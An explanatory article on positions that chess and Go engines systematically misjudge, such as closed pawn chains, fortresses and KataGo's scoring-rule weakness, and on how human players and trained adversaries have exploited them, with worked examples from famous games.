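# Positions that Go and chess engines consistently misjudge, and how opponents exploit them

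## How engines judge positions, and when a misjudgement can be exploited

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves. Computers overtook the best human chess players in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and the best Go players in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, playing with a two-stone handicap, won a three-game series 2–1 against KataGo, the strongest Go engine. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called the match historic.

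Even strong engines repeatedly misjudge certain kinds of positions. Chess engines have scored blocked positions as winning when neither side could make progress, and Go engines have scored groups of stones as safe when the opponent was about to capture them. An opponent who knows about such an error can steer the game towards it, and some far weaker players have beaten engines this way. How they can do so depends on a few rules of each game and on how engines score positions.

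### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The rules forbid placing a stone where it would have no liberties, unless it captures something. An opponent can therefore kill a group with one eye by filling every outside liberty and playing in the eye last, but cannot kill a group with two eyes, because neither eye is ever the last liberty. Some eyes are false, because the opponent can force the owner to fill them in. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, describes the usual test in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo,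 the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This test works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops back on itself.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Computer programs mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones surround. White also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. Human players agree at the end to remove doomed stones, but Tromp-Taylor scoring counts them unless they have been captured. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won only by exploiting this rule. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, so the empty points there did not count for KataGo, and induced KataGo to pass before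 capturing them. The program won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead.

Chess players measure material in pawns. On the scale beginners learn, a knight or a bishop is worth 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces this scale to the Modenese School of the 18th century. Engines report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +200 means an advantage worth roughly two extra pawns. But only checkmate wins, so a side that is a rook ahead and cannot break through ends up with a draw. A player may claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

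### Scoring a position and looking ahead

Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, so no program can play every line to the end. Engines search some way ahead and estimate the outcome from there. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

The evaluation function scores a position without looking ahead. For decades programmers wrote it by hand as a sum of terms, adding points for an extra pawn or active pieces and subtracting them for an exposed king. The chess engine Stockfish worked this way up to version 11, according to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021). Version 12 added a four-layer neural network, small enough to run on an ordinary processor and trained to predict the score that the hand-written function gave after a moderately deep search. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed the hand-written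 function. Hand-written functions misjudge positions when they lack a relevant term or when the terms do not simply add up, while learned functions do so when similar positions were rare or wrongly labelled in the training data.

Stockfish combines its evaluation with alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot change the result. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After checking all of Black's replies to the first, the search finds that White keeps at least +50 centipawns. The first reply it checks to the second move leaves White at −100. The search can skip Black's other replies to that move, because they cannot raise its value above −100, and the first move is already better.

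The score at the top of the search tree is the score of one position at the end of one line of play. If the evaluation function overrates a certain kind of position, and the engine can reach one by force, the inflated score reaches the top unchanged. Choosing the maximum makes the error slightly worse, because among equally good moves the engine picks the one it overrates most.

Stockfish also saves time by searching moves that come late in its ordering to a smaller depth, on the assumption that better moves come first. Maharaj and colleagues saw this fail on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame that stumped several grandmasters at a tournament in 1987. White wins with a knight check and, two moves later, a bishop check that gives up a piece. At depth 30 (counting each side's turn as one), Stockfish 14 evaluated White as almost three pawns behind and did not list the winning check among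 its five best moves. At depth 39, after 18 minutes on a modest home processor, it evaluated White as four pawns ahead. The researchers argue that Stockfish was slow to find the win because the sacrifice was near the end of its move list.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of positions by sampling. Each sample, or visit, starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the most promising move until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position and estimates who is winning. Older programs made the estimate with a playout, a game finished quickly with simple or random moves, while newer ones use a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. The program then updates the average estimate for every position along the path. When the search ends, it generally plays the move with the most visits.

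"Most promising" has an exact meaning. In the version that Wang and colleagues set out for KataGo, slightly simplified here, the side to move picks the move $c$ with the largest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate over all positions so far explored beyond $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, $n(c)$ is the number of visits the move has had, $N$ is the number that all moves from this position have had, and $\alpha$ sets how adventurous the search is. (When the opponent is to move, the signs turn round.) The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as a move collects visits, and it scales with the policy network's opinion. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $N = 100$. A favourite with probability 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.55 comes to about 0.62. A move with probability 0.02, one visit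 and an average of 0.50 comes to 0.60, and waits. Had the policy network given that second move 0.20, it would come to 1.50 and get the next visit immediately. A move that the policy network dismisses can go nearly unexamined for a long time.

This is roughly what happened to Leela Chess Zero, the best-known chess engine to use MCTS, on a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle with a forced mate. Maharaj and colleagues let it search 60 million positions. It spent 92.5 percent of them on a capture and 7.4 percent on the winning check, and never found the mate. Its policy network had initially given the capture a probability of 15.8 percent and the check 7.4 percent. When they played the first move for it, it found the rest within 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million.

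However, averaging can hide a strong reply by the opponent. If 90 visits beyond a move end in positions scored 0.60 and 10 find a reply that wins outright for the opponent, the move's average is 0.54, while alpha-beta would mark the move as lost as soon as it found the reply. Further visits concentrate on the strong reply and lower the average, but this takes time, which is why MCTS has trouble with search traps, moves that look good but allow the opponent a short forced win.

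### Learning from self-play

The policy and value networks learn from games the engine plays against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games, ran 1,600 simulations before each move, by the account in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and stored three things for every position: the position $s$, the share of visits $\pi$ that the search gave each move, and the final result $z$ of the game. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities $p$ and its value estimate $v$ make the following as small as possible:

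$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{T}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices. The last keeps the network's weights $\theta$ from growing too large. Because the search plays better than the network alone, the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network makes the next round of search stronger.

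Wu points out in the Go Magic interview that a game gives feedback on hundreds of individual moves but only one signal about who won, so the value network, which predicts the winner, learns more slowly and with more noise than the policy network. Self-play training can also preserve a blind spot. If the policy network gives a good move almost no weight, the search seldom visits it, and the search's visit counts are then used to train the next policy network. The value network gets no training on positions that never arise in self-play.

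Three engines appear throughout what follows.

- Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that runs alpha-beta search over a small neural network, at more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, by Stockfish's own figures. It took its 19th title in the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2026, beating an engine called Reckless in the final, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reported.
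- Leela Chess Zero began as a volunteer effort to reproduce AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that carried the AlphaGo Zero method over to chess, and it pairs MCTS with a much larger network than Stockfish's. That network is now a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, according to the developers' announcement in Jung's *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur* (2026).
- KataGo is Wu's open-source Go engine, which uses MCTS and learns from self-play games that volunteers generate on their own machines, more than 106 million of them in the current public run. In August 2026 KataGo uploaded its first transformer networks to that run and began moving self-play over to them.

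Stockfish's developers trained the version 19 network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Any bias in Leela's scores could therefore carry over into Stockfish's.

### Systematic misvaluation

An engine can lose without misjudging the position. KataGo lost the last game of its match against Shin, but computer analysis gave Shin a 99 percent chance of winning at the start, thanks to the handicap, and never less than 95 percent afterwards.

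A misjudgement is a gap between the engine's score and the true value, meaning the result with perfect play from there on. Both have to be on one scale, so let a win count as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and convert the engine's score to the same range. Take a position type $T$, a set of positions that share some feature one can describe, such as a locked chain of pawns. The systematic misvaluation of the type is the mean error across it,

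$$b(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\bigl(s(x) - v(x)\bigr),$$

with $s(x)$ the engine's score for its own side and $v(x)$ the true value. The mean matters because errors on single positions are unavoidable. With the usual half-point komi, Go has no draws, so every true value is 0 or 1, and a score of 0.70 is wrong whichever it is. If the engine's side wins 70 percent of the positions that it scores at 0.70, the errors cancel and the score is a fair statement of uncertainty.

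Here are two invented types of five chess positions each, all of them draws with perfect play, so that every true value is 0.5.

| | Engine's five scores | Mean error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.30, 0.70, 0.20, 0.65, 0.65 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Type B | 0.70, 0.66, 0.72, 0.68, 0.74 | +0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose an engine is equally inaccurate on two types of position. On type A, it overrates some positions and underrates others, so its errors roughly cancel out on average. On type B, its errors are all in the same direction, and only this second pattern is systematic misvaluation.

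In practice, $v(x)$ is hard to determine. Exact values are available for a few small or simplified positions. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that Romein and Bal checked the best programs for the board game Awari against a perfect-play database, and two that experts had considered nearly perfect played a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time. For other positions, researchers use a stronger engine or a deeper search as the reference. Tang and colleagues, who study the value of individual chess pieces, use Stockfish 17 at depth 20 as their ground truth. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a study that uses this method cannot detect errors that Stockfish makes consistently.

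### When an opponent can use it

An engine's misjudgement is exploitable if an opponent can deliberately bring it about and get a better result from it. The engine must consistently overrate or consistently underrate a type of position, even after further search, and must not avoid such positions when the opponent steers towards them.

Without a consistent direction there is nothing to aim for. Someone who steers the engine into type A gains in one game what they give back in the next. (A player could memorise one particular game in which the engine blunders, but a little randomness in the engine's choices spoils that.)

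Search removes an error when it reaches positions where the evaluation function no longer makes it. Stockfish's misjudgement of Plaskett's puzzle disappeared with time, and faster hardware would have removed it sooner. Searching deeper does not help with errors about features that outlast the search. If a pawn chain will stay locked for forty moves, every position within reach has the same locked chain, and the evaluation function makes the same mistake on each. How the error changes with depth or visits is therefore one of the most useful measurements for any suspected weakness.

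The opponent also has to reach the misjudged position by legal moves, while the engine chooses half of them. Wang and colleagues make this point about work by Lan and colleagues (2022), who found that adding two chosen moves to a Go board could make KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. One of those moves is KataGo's own, and Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who can dictate the engine's moves could simply make it resign.

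How easily an opponent can exploit the engine's own preferences depends on whether the engine overrates or underrates a position. Suppose it can choose between a position of type B, which it scores at 0.70 but is really worth 0.50, and another that it correctly scores at 0.60. It chooses type B and loses a tenth of a point, with little effort from the opponent. If the engine underrates a type of position, it avoids positions that are better for it than it calculates. That is harder to exploit, though an opponent may still gain by threatening to enter such a position if the engine makes concessions to avoid it.

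### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Exploitability measures how much better the best possible opponent does against a fixed player than it would against perfect play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the opponent averages 0.25 per game. Perfect play would hold that average to 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

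Nobody can compute a Go engine's exploitability exactly, since that would mean finding the best possible opponent. Researchers instead train an adversary, a program whose only aim is to beat one fixed engine, called the victim. The adversary's results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If the two sides alternate colours, perfect play would hold any opponent to an average score of 0.5, so an adversary that wins 97 percent of its games shows an exploitability of at least 0.47.

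The KataGo project rates its networks by playing them against one another. It includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may still be somewhat inflated because KataGo networks play only other KataGo networks. These ratings would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

An opponent with a high win rate against an engine may be exploiting a specific weakness or may be stronger overall. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and a human amateur beats the adversary. This cycle would be impossible if playing strength were a single quantity, because the adversary would have to be both stronger and weaker than the amateur. The adversary must therefore be winning through something particular to KataGo.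 The absence of a cycle would not rule out a specific weakness, because a strong all-round player who also knew the trick would beat everybody.

The finding also affects how far self-play can be trusted. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, but in non-transitive games self-play can cycle between strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) had argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, which would limit this cycling to early training. However, KataGo was already well above human professionals when the adversary beat it.

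## Closed positions against hand-written chess evaluations, 2003 to 2008

Long before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, human players steered chess programs into positions the programs misjudged. Anti-computer play means choosing moves because a program handles the resulting position badly, even if a person would handle it well. By the early 2000s the best programs calculated short sequences of captures and threats more reliably than any human, so the usual advice was to avoid open fights and play for slow advantages. Vladimir Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz this way in October 2002, then lost a later one after sacrificing a piece to attack. In November 2003 ChessBase, which publishes Fritz, announced an article by the statistician Jeff Sonas linking aggressive human play with failure against computers (ChessBase, 2003).

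The slowest games are closed ones, in which the central pawns block each other. Rooks, bishops and queens have few open lines, and captures are rare. A search many moves deep mostly reaches the same position with the pieces rearranged.

### Kasparov against X3D Fritz

Kasparov played four games against X3D Fritz in New York in November 2003. Harding's *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* recounts that he lost the second to a simple blunder in a good position when he was running short of time. He began the third game a point behind. *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)* gives all the moves of that game, with notes by the grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2003).

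Chess players name squares by a letter, a to h from White's left, and a number, 1 to 8 from White's side. Kasparov advanced his c-pawn to c5 on move 6 and brought his b-pawn to b6 by move 12. Fritz helped him by pushing its own e-pawn to e4 on move 10, which closed the centre. Four pairs of pawns now stood head to head:

| | b-file | c-file | d-file | e-file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | b7 | c6 | d5 | e4 |
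| White | b6 | c5 | d4 | e3 |

Pawns move straight ahead and capture diagonally, and none of these eight could move or capture. To open such a position, a player needs a pawn break, advancing a free pawn until it attacks the chain and forces an exchange. Black's free pawns were on the f-, g- and h-files, and the natural break was to push the f-pawn to f4, against White's pawn on e3. The Washington Times (2003) called a kingside pawn advance Black's only hope, and Mueller gives a knight retreat followed by the f-pawn's advance as the right plan from move 18 onwards. The plan was not necessarily hopeless, since Paul Keres, playing Black, beat Samuel Reshevsky from almost the same pawn chain in 1948.

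Fritz never moved its f-, g- or h-pawn, and from move 11 to the end its only pawn move was a capture on a6. Its queen went from d7 to e6, h6 and g6, then back to e6 and d7, and its king moved into the corner, out and in again. Kasparov meanwhile took the stranded pawn on a5, moved his king to a1 behind his own pawns, and pushed his a-pawn to a6, which broke up Black's queenside. Fritz's operators resigned on move 45.

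Fritz's score barely reflected any of this. Mueller was surprised that it showed no big disadvantage even after Kasparov took the a5 pawn on move 16. According to ChessBase's report at the time, Fritz still had White only about a pawn and a half ahead when Black resigned. White was one pawn up in material, so only about half a pawn of the score accounted for everything else in the position, including a pawn on b6 that, in ChessBase's analysis, Black could not stop from promoting.

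Mueller wondered whether Fritz left its f-pawn at home because the programmers had forbidden it to weaken its king's position. That possibility fits how hand-written evaluation functions work. They generally reward pawns that shelter the king, so pushing one lowers the score immediately. The benefit comes only after the f-pawn has reached f4, pawns have been exchanged, and the pieces have moved over to use the open line. If that takes more moves than the search looks ahead, the score includes the penalty but not the benefit.

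### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, named this kind of failure the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He attributed it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search, because the program cannot account for anything that happens after the last position it searches. Programs already extended the search at that point by trying captures, so as not to stop in the middle of an exchange, but this quiescence search left out quieter threats.

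The standard example comes from his thesis, and Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells it in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then Black pushes another pawn to c4 and traps it. The program searches three plies (a ply is one turn by one side) and then looks only at captures. Counted in pawns on the beginners' scale, the calculation goes roughly like this:

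1. If the bishop retreats at once, Black's push to c4 falls within the three plies, and the captures that follow show the bishop lost. Score: −3.
2. If White first pushes a pawn to e5, Black takes it, and the bishop retreats on the third ply. Black's push to c4 would come fourth, and because it is not a capture the quiescence search skips it. Score: −1. The program plays this.
3. On its next turn the threat is still there. White now gives up a rook for a bishop, Black recaptures, and the retreat to b3 again falls on the last ply. This costs another 2, which is less than a bishop.

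Black then pushes to c4 and wins the bishop anyway, so White has lost about 6 points of material instead of 3. Berliner had watched programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a large lead into a hopeless position, which he called the negative horizon effect in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a small gain too early because a larger one lies beyond its search depth. He argued that searching deeper only moves the horizon.

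Fritz's aimless play more closely resembles another example in Berliner's thesis, since Fritz was not throwing away material to delay a loss. In a simple endgame, a program of the time would move its king to the most central square available, because the evaluation function rewarded a central king. On the next turn it had to move, and every move lowered the score, so it stepped back as little as possible. The winning plan was a long king walk around the side of the board, through squares that the function scored as worse. Berliner classed this under the need for a global strategy. In a closed position, nearly all moves score about the same, and the program picks among them based on differences unrelated to any plan. Kasparov's plan ran from a small pawn move on move 20 to the capture on a6 on move 43, or 47 plies. Fifteen years later, engines still searched only somewhat more than 25 plies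 in ordinary play, according to *Achilles heel of Chess engines*, a post on the Leela Chess Zero blog.

### Nakamura against Rybka

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura took the method further on the Internet Chess Club, a server where strong players met engines in very fast games. In February 2008 the chess writer Dana Mackenzie passed on a reader's account of Nakamura giving up a piece or two to set up a blockade, then drawing by the fifty-move rule. The computer was rated 3600 and Nakamura 3300. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 300 points below an opponent should score about 15 percent, so each draw raised Nakamura's rating.

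Nakamura won the best-known of these games against Rybka, then the leading engine. Rybka had White, and each side had three minutes for the whole game. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura opened passively and invited Rybka to gain space, and Rybka pushed its pawns until they were hopelessly blocked. He then twice gave up a rook for a bishop or knight, which put Rybka about four pawns ahead on the beginners' scale. But a rook's 5-point value depends on open lines, and there were none. Hand-written evaluation functions could include a separate term for how freely a piece moves, but such terms adjusted a rook's value without cancelling it.

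Rybka could not break through, and to avoid an approaching draw it pushed a pawn, which opened the position in Nakamura's favour. He broke in, promoted mostly to bishops instead of queens, and gave mate on move 271. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, shows the position after move 174 and agrees that Rybka spoiled it to avoid a draw while ahead in material. Klein says the draw would have come by repetition, while Copeland says it would have come by the fifty-move rule. The engine's choice would be the same either way, because programs score both kinds of draw as zero.

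Neither account gives Rybka's scores, so the figures here are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose the program scores every blocked position at +400 centipawns on material and searches 20 plies ahead. The fifty-move rule takes effect after 100 plies. For the first 80, every line the program examines ends at +400, so it shuffles its pieces. After that, quiet lines start to end in a draw, scored 0, while a pawn break that loses a pawn resets the count and ends at +300. The program therefore plays the break at some point before the count runs out, even though the break actually loses and quiet moves would draw.

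The operator of the engine Zappa had already used this reasoning to win a game against Rybka in 2007, during a ten-game match in Mexico. Peter Doggers, who was standing by the board, reports in *What a way to win* that Rybka's operator offered a draw around move 100 of game 4. Zappa's operator declined, although Zappa had a safe defence and no winning chances. He knew that Rybka scored itself above 0.00 because of its extra material, and that it would give up a pawn to avoid a draw when the fifty moves were nearly over. It did, and Zappa won the game and later the match, 5.5 to 4.5. This is better evidence for the mechanism than Nakamura's win, because the operator predicted the error.

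### Contempt

Many programs also had a setting called contempt, which made them avoid draws against opponents they ought to beat. It is the number of centipawns by which an engine scores a draw below zero. Mediocre Chess's programming guide *Contempt factor* uses 50, so the engine scores a draw as −50 and accepts one only when its alternatives score lower. The following table compares a draw with a pawn break under different settings.

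| Contempt | Score of the draw | Score of the pawn break | Engine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +300 | the break |
| 0 | 0 | −30 | the draw |
| 50 | −50 | −30 | the break |
| 50 | −50 | −80 | the draw |

The first row is the Rybka case. An engine that overrates its position by hundreds of centipawns will refuse the draw even without a contempt setting, and neither account of Nakamura's game mentions one. Contempt matters in the third row, where the engine plays the break even though its evaluation function correctly scores it as a slight concession.

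Making a small concession to avoid a draw is often a sound bet against a weaker opponent. An engine rated 300 points higher expects 0.85 points from a fresh game, while a draw yields 0.5. But the rating difference is an average over all kinds of positions, and it mostly reflects calculation, which counts for little when the pawns are locked. *Contempt Factor*, a page on a chess programming wiki, describes dodging fifty-move draws as potentially dangerous and gives as its example a loss by the engine HIARCS to the weaker Alaric. A bad draw score can also make an engine take a draw when it should play on. In 1990 the program Échec, set to treat its opponent as too strong, repeated moves for a draw in an almost won game.

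### How good the evidence is

The two famous games are a small and selected sample. Kasparov won this way once in a four-game match, which ended 2–2 after he drew the last game. Nobody seems to have counted how many games Nakamura lost before his win. Copeland, who watched some of these sessions live and calls his memory slightly shaky, recalls masters mostly managing only draws and finding winning methods by trial and error.

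The blitz game is also harder to interpret because it was so fast. Three minutes over 271 moves averages two-thirds of a second per move, and by Copeland's account Rybka was in severe time trouble when it missed the defence that would have held. Harding argues that fast games normally favour the machine because humans blunder under time pressure, but that advantage shrinks when there are no tactics to blunder into. Kasparov's game is stronger evidence on this point because Fritz had far more time and its score was still wrong at the end.

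The opponents also chose the setting, so these games are a poor guide to how often programs went wrong in general, but they do show how an opponent could exploit one. In both games the program helped its opponent, Fritz by closing the centre and Rybka by taking space and then material, because its evaluation function rated those moves more highly.

### What later engines changed

Programmers knew about the weakness but found it hard to express as a rule. Klein writes that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves, hoping to turn the answer into a rule. The player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that."

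Deeper search accounted for much of the engines' improvement in closed positions. In 2014 Nakamura played Stockfish four games, two with Rybka's help and two with an extra pawn, and lost 3–1. Mike Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that both losses came when Nakamura pressed for a win instead of settling for a draw. According to the Leela blog post, engines in 2018 still shuffled endlessly in closed positions, but opponents could no longer trick them into spoiling their own game, and the engines found the breakthrough far more often. This is a general impression from people who follow engines closely, not a count.

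Contempt lasted longer than the old trick did. Costalba (2012) added it to Stockfish as an experiment, switched off by default. In *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (Nicolet, 2018), the default was 20 centipawns, meant to stop the engine from simplifying too early when slightly behind. Later that year it rose to 24. The principle, given in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847* (Vizvezdenec, 2018), was to use the highest value that did not worsen results against a version without contempt. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, removed the option after several failed attempts to make it work with the new neural evaluation. Stockfish now scores a draw as a draw, but it still has to recognise the position as drawn, and the Leela post describes fortresses as the biggest weakness that engines had left.

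## Fortresses that Stockfish scores as wins

A fortress is a position in which one side is ahead in material, sometimes by a huge margin, but cannot win if the other side defends correctly. The example below has nine pieces, two more than the largest complete endgame databases cover, but a reader can check it by hand. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) includes it in a test set for chess programs.

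| | King | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | b5 | f7 | e4, f5, g6 |
| Black | f8 | none | e5, f6, g7 |

White is a bishop ahead, but every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn and none can capture anything. White's light-squared bishop can never attack Black's pawns, which all stand on dark squares. White's king cannot take them either, because the g7 pawn guards f6, the f6 pawn guards e5, and Black's king stays near g7. Black draws by moving the king between f8 and e7. If White's king takes control of e7 while Black's king is on f8, the result is stalemate, which is also a draw. If the bishop leaves its diagonal, Black's king can also use g8 and h8.

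The test set also has a version with nine light-squared bishops. White is 27 points ahead on the beginners' scale but still cannot win, because light-squared bishops cannot attack dark squares.

### Why searching deeper does not help

In the position with one bishop, every sensible line leaves White a bishop ahead, whether the engine searches to depth 10 or depth 40, so an engine that counts the bishop at full value scores White about three pawns ahead. Only the fifty-move rule forces the game to end, and each pawn move restarts its count, so a side with three spare pawn moves can delay the draw for almost 400 plies. This is another example of the horizon effect, except that here the engine can keep delaying the draw.

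When a side is really winning, its score normally rises as the search goes deeper. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposes identifying fortresses by the absence of this rise. Its main example is a 1970 game in which László Hazai, who was losing, offered his queen for a knight. Arshak Petrosian, playing White, took it. A few pawn moves later the position was locked, and Petrosian had a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. He could have won by ignoring the queen and attacking a weak pawn on a5. The leading programs of 2012 all took the queen too. In the locked position, Rybka scored White 6.74 to 6.80 pawns ahead at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. Guid and Bratko also tested Rybka and another top engine, Houdini, on twelve fortresses from Mark Dvoretsky's endgame manual. In all twelve, the scores barely changed beyond a certain depth.

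However, scores can stay flat in won positions. Guid and Bratko describe a 2006 version of Rybka that gave every winning position with king and rook against king a score of 4.92 once it searched at least 4 plies. The scores did not show which positions were closer to checkmate, and when searching 10 plies Rybka failed to mate within fifty moves in 19 of 100 games. Another of their positions looks like a fortress, but White can break through by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. Rybka did not suggest the first sacrifice at any depth up to 30, though it chose the move at depth 17 when they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move. A flat score may therefore only mean that the engine neglected the winning line.

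### How a trained network learns the same error

Stockfish's first neural network trained on search scores, which works well when search corrects the mistakes of the hand-written evaluation function. In a fortress, search returns the same inflated score as that function, and the network learns it as correct.

A network trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and a target $t(x)$ does best by outputting the average target for any group of positions it cannot distinguish. If the search overrates a type of position by $b$, so that $t(x) = v(x) + b$, where $v(x)$ is the true value, then a perfectly trained network also outputs $v(x) + b$. A larger network or more data only reproduces the error more accurately. For example, if the true value is 0.5 and the search score is 0.95, the network learns 0.95. Averaging the search score equally with the actual result of the game,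 a draw, lowers the target to 0.725, which is still a clear advantage.

Leela's value network learns from game results instead. When a fortress arises in self-play, the stronger side fails to break through and the game ends in a draw, so the label is correct even if both players' scores were wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a Leela network trained this way on 500 million self-play games with about 200 positions each. However, the network only learns about fortresses that occur in those games. The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks on a collection of fortresses in 2021. According to Zahavy and colleagues, even the best one did not solve them all with a million simulations, and it sometimes played the correct move without evaluating the position correctly.

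Stockfish now trains on scores from Leela, which should help with the fortresses that Leela recognises and cannot help with the others.

### Two fortresses against Stockfish

In game 189 of the 23rd rapid event of Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Monroe and Chalmers report that Stockfish scored one position from this game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and that its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. They estimate that +3 corresponds to a winning probability of over 99 percent. Searching 11 billion positions takes about 22 seconds at the top speed Stockfish's developers advertise, so Stockfish had time to look far ahead.

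Monroe and Chalmers later gave the same position to their largest network, without any search. The network put 92.8 percent of its policy on the only drawing move, and estimated a 2.2 percent chance of winning, 76.3 percent of drawing and 21.5 percent of losing. Counting a draw as half a point, that is an expected score of 0.40 for Leela's side, 0.10 below the true value. Stockfish overrated its own side by almost 0.5, the largest possible error on a drawn position. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show their network at its best, so it doesn't show how often Leela gets fortresses right.

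In the second fortress, Leela gave up its queen. In April 2025 Stockfish had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Leela's king and was about to win a pawn on h6. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Stockfish considered the position practically won. On move 47 Leela captured on f5 with its queen, and Stockfish recaptured with a pawn. Stockfish's remaining queen and rooks had no square through which to enter Leela's position. On move 83 it gave up a rook for a pawn on e5 and exchanged the other rooks to try to get its queen in, but Leela's pieces covered every entry square. The game record in Uski's *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0* shows that each side had 30 minutes plus five seconds a move, and that the organisers' software declared a draw after 132 moves.

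The timing of the rook sacrifice suggests that the fifty-move rule played a part. The last capture The Spectator Australia records before the sacrifice came on move 48. If neither side moved a pawn in the moves it leaves out, the draw was 15 moves (30 plies) away when Stockfish gave up the rook, well within its search depth. The sacrifice may also simply have been the best practical try.

### Penrose's positions

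The physicist Roger Penrose composed a position for a similar purpose, to show something that people understand and computers do not. Black has nearly everything:

| | King | Other pieces | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | e2 | none | a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | a6 | queen a5; rooks a4, b5; bishops e5, f4, g3 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black's own pawns hem in the queen and both rooks, and White's c6 pawn stops the Black king from leaving through b7. Only Black's three bishops can move, and all of them travel on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Two of White's pawns can each capture a rook, but either capture opens the position and loses.

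Datta points out in the newspaper column *CHESS#1244* that every engine scores White as lost here and yet defends the position without a mistake. The wrong score does no harm at this stage because the engine only has to rank its moves, and it scores the captures even worse than the king moves. The score does harm earlier, when an engine chooses whether to enter such a position.

Zahavy and colleagues compiled a set of 53 positions from two Penrose positions, variations on them and other fortresses. A program solves a position if its score after searching is within 0.25 of the true result, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Because 46 of the positions are draws, a program that called everything a draw would solve 87 percent. A low solve rate therefore means that an engine is scoring draws as wins or losses.

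Researchers tested whether a varied team would do better than a single AlphaZero network. The team was one network with an extra input that selected which of ten players it acted as. During training, nine of the players got an extra reward for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate, and the reward shrank to zero once they differed enough. The other, Player 0, trained only to win. The researchers also tested Stockfish 8, Stockfish 15 and Crystal, a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis modified to solve difficult positions, which includes code for detecting fortresses. In the short test, the conventional engines had 2 minutes per position and the AlphaZero networks had a million simulations. In the long test, these limits rose to 20 minutes and 100 million simulations.

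| Percentage of the 53 positions solved | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Crystal | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| AlphaZero, one network | 40.9 | 45.3 |
| Team, player 0 alone | 40.9 | 50.3 |
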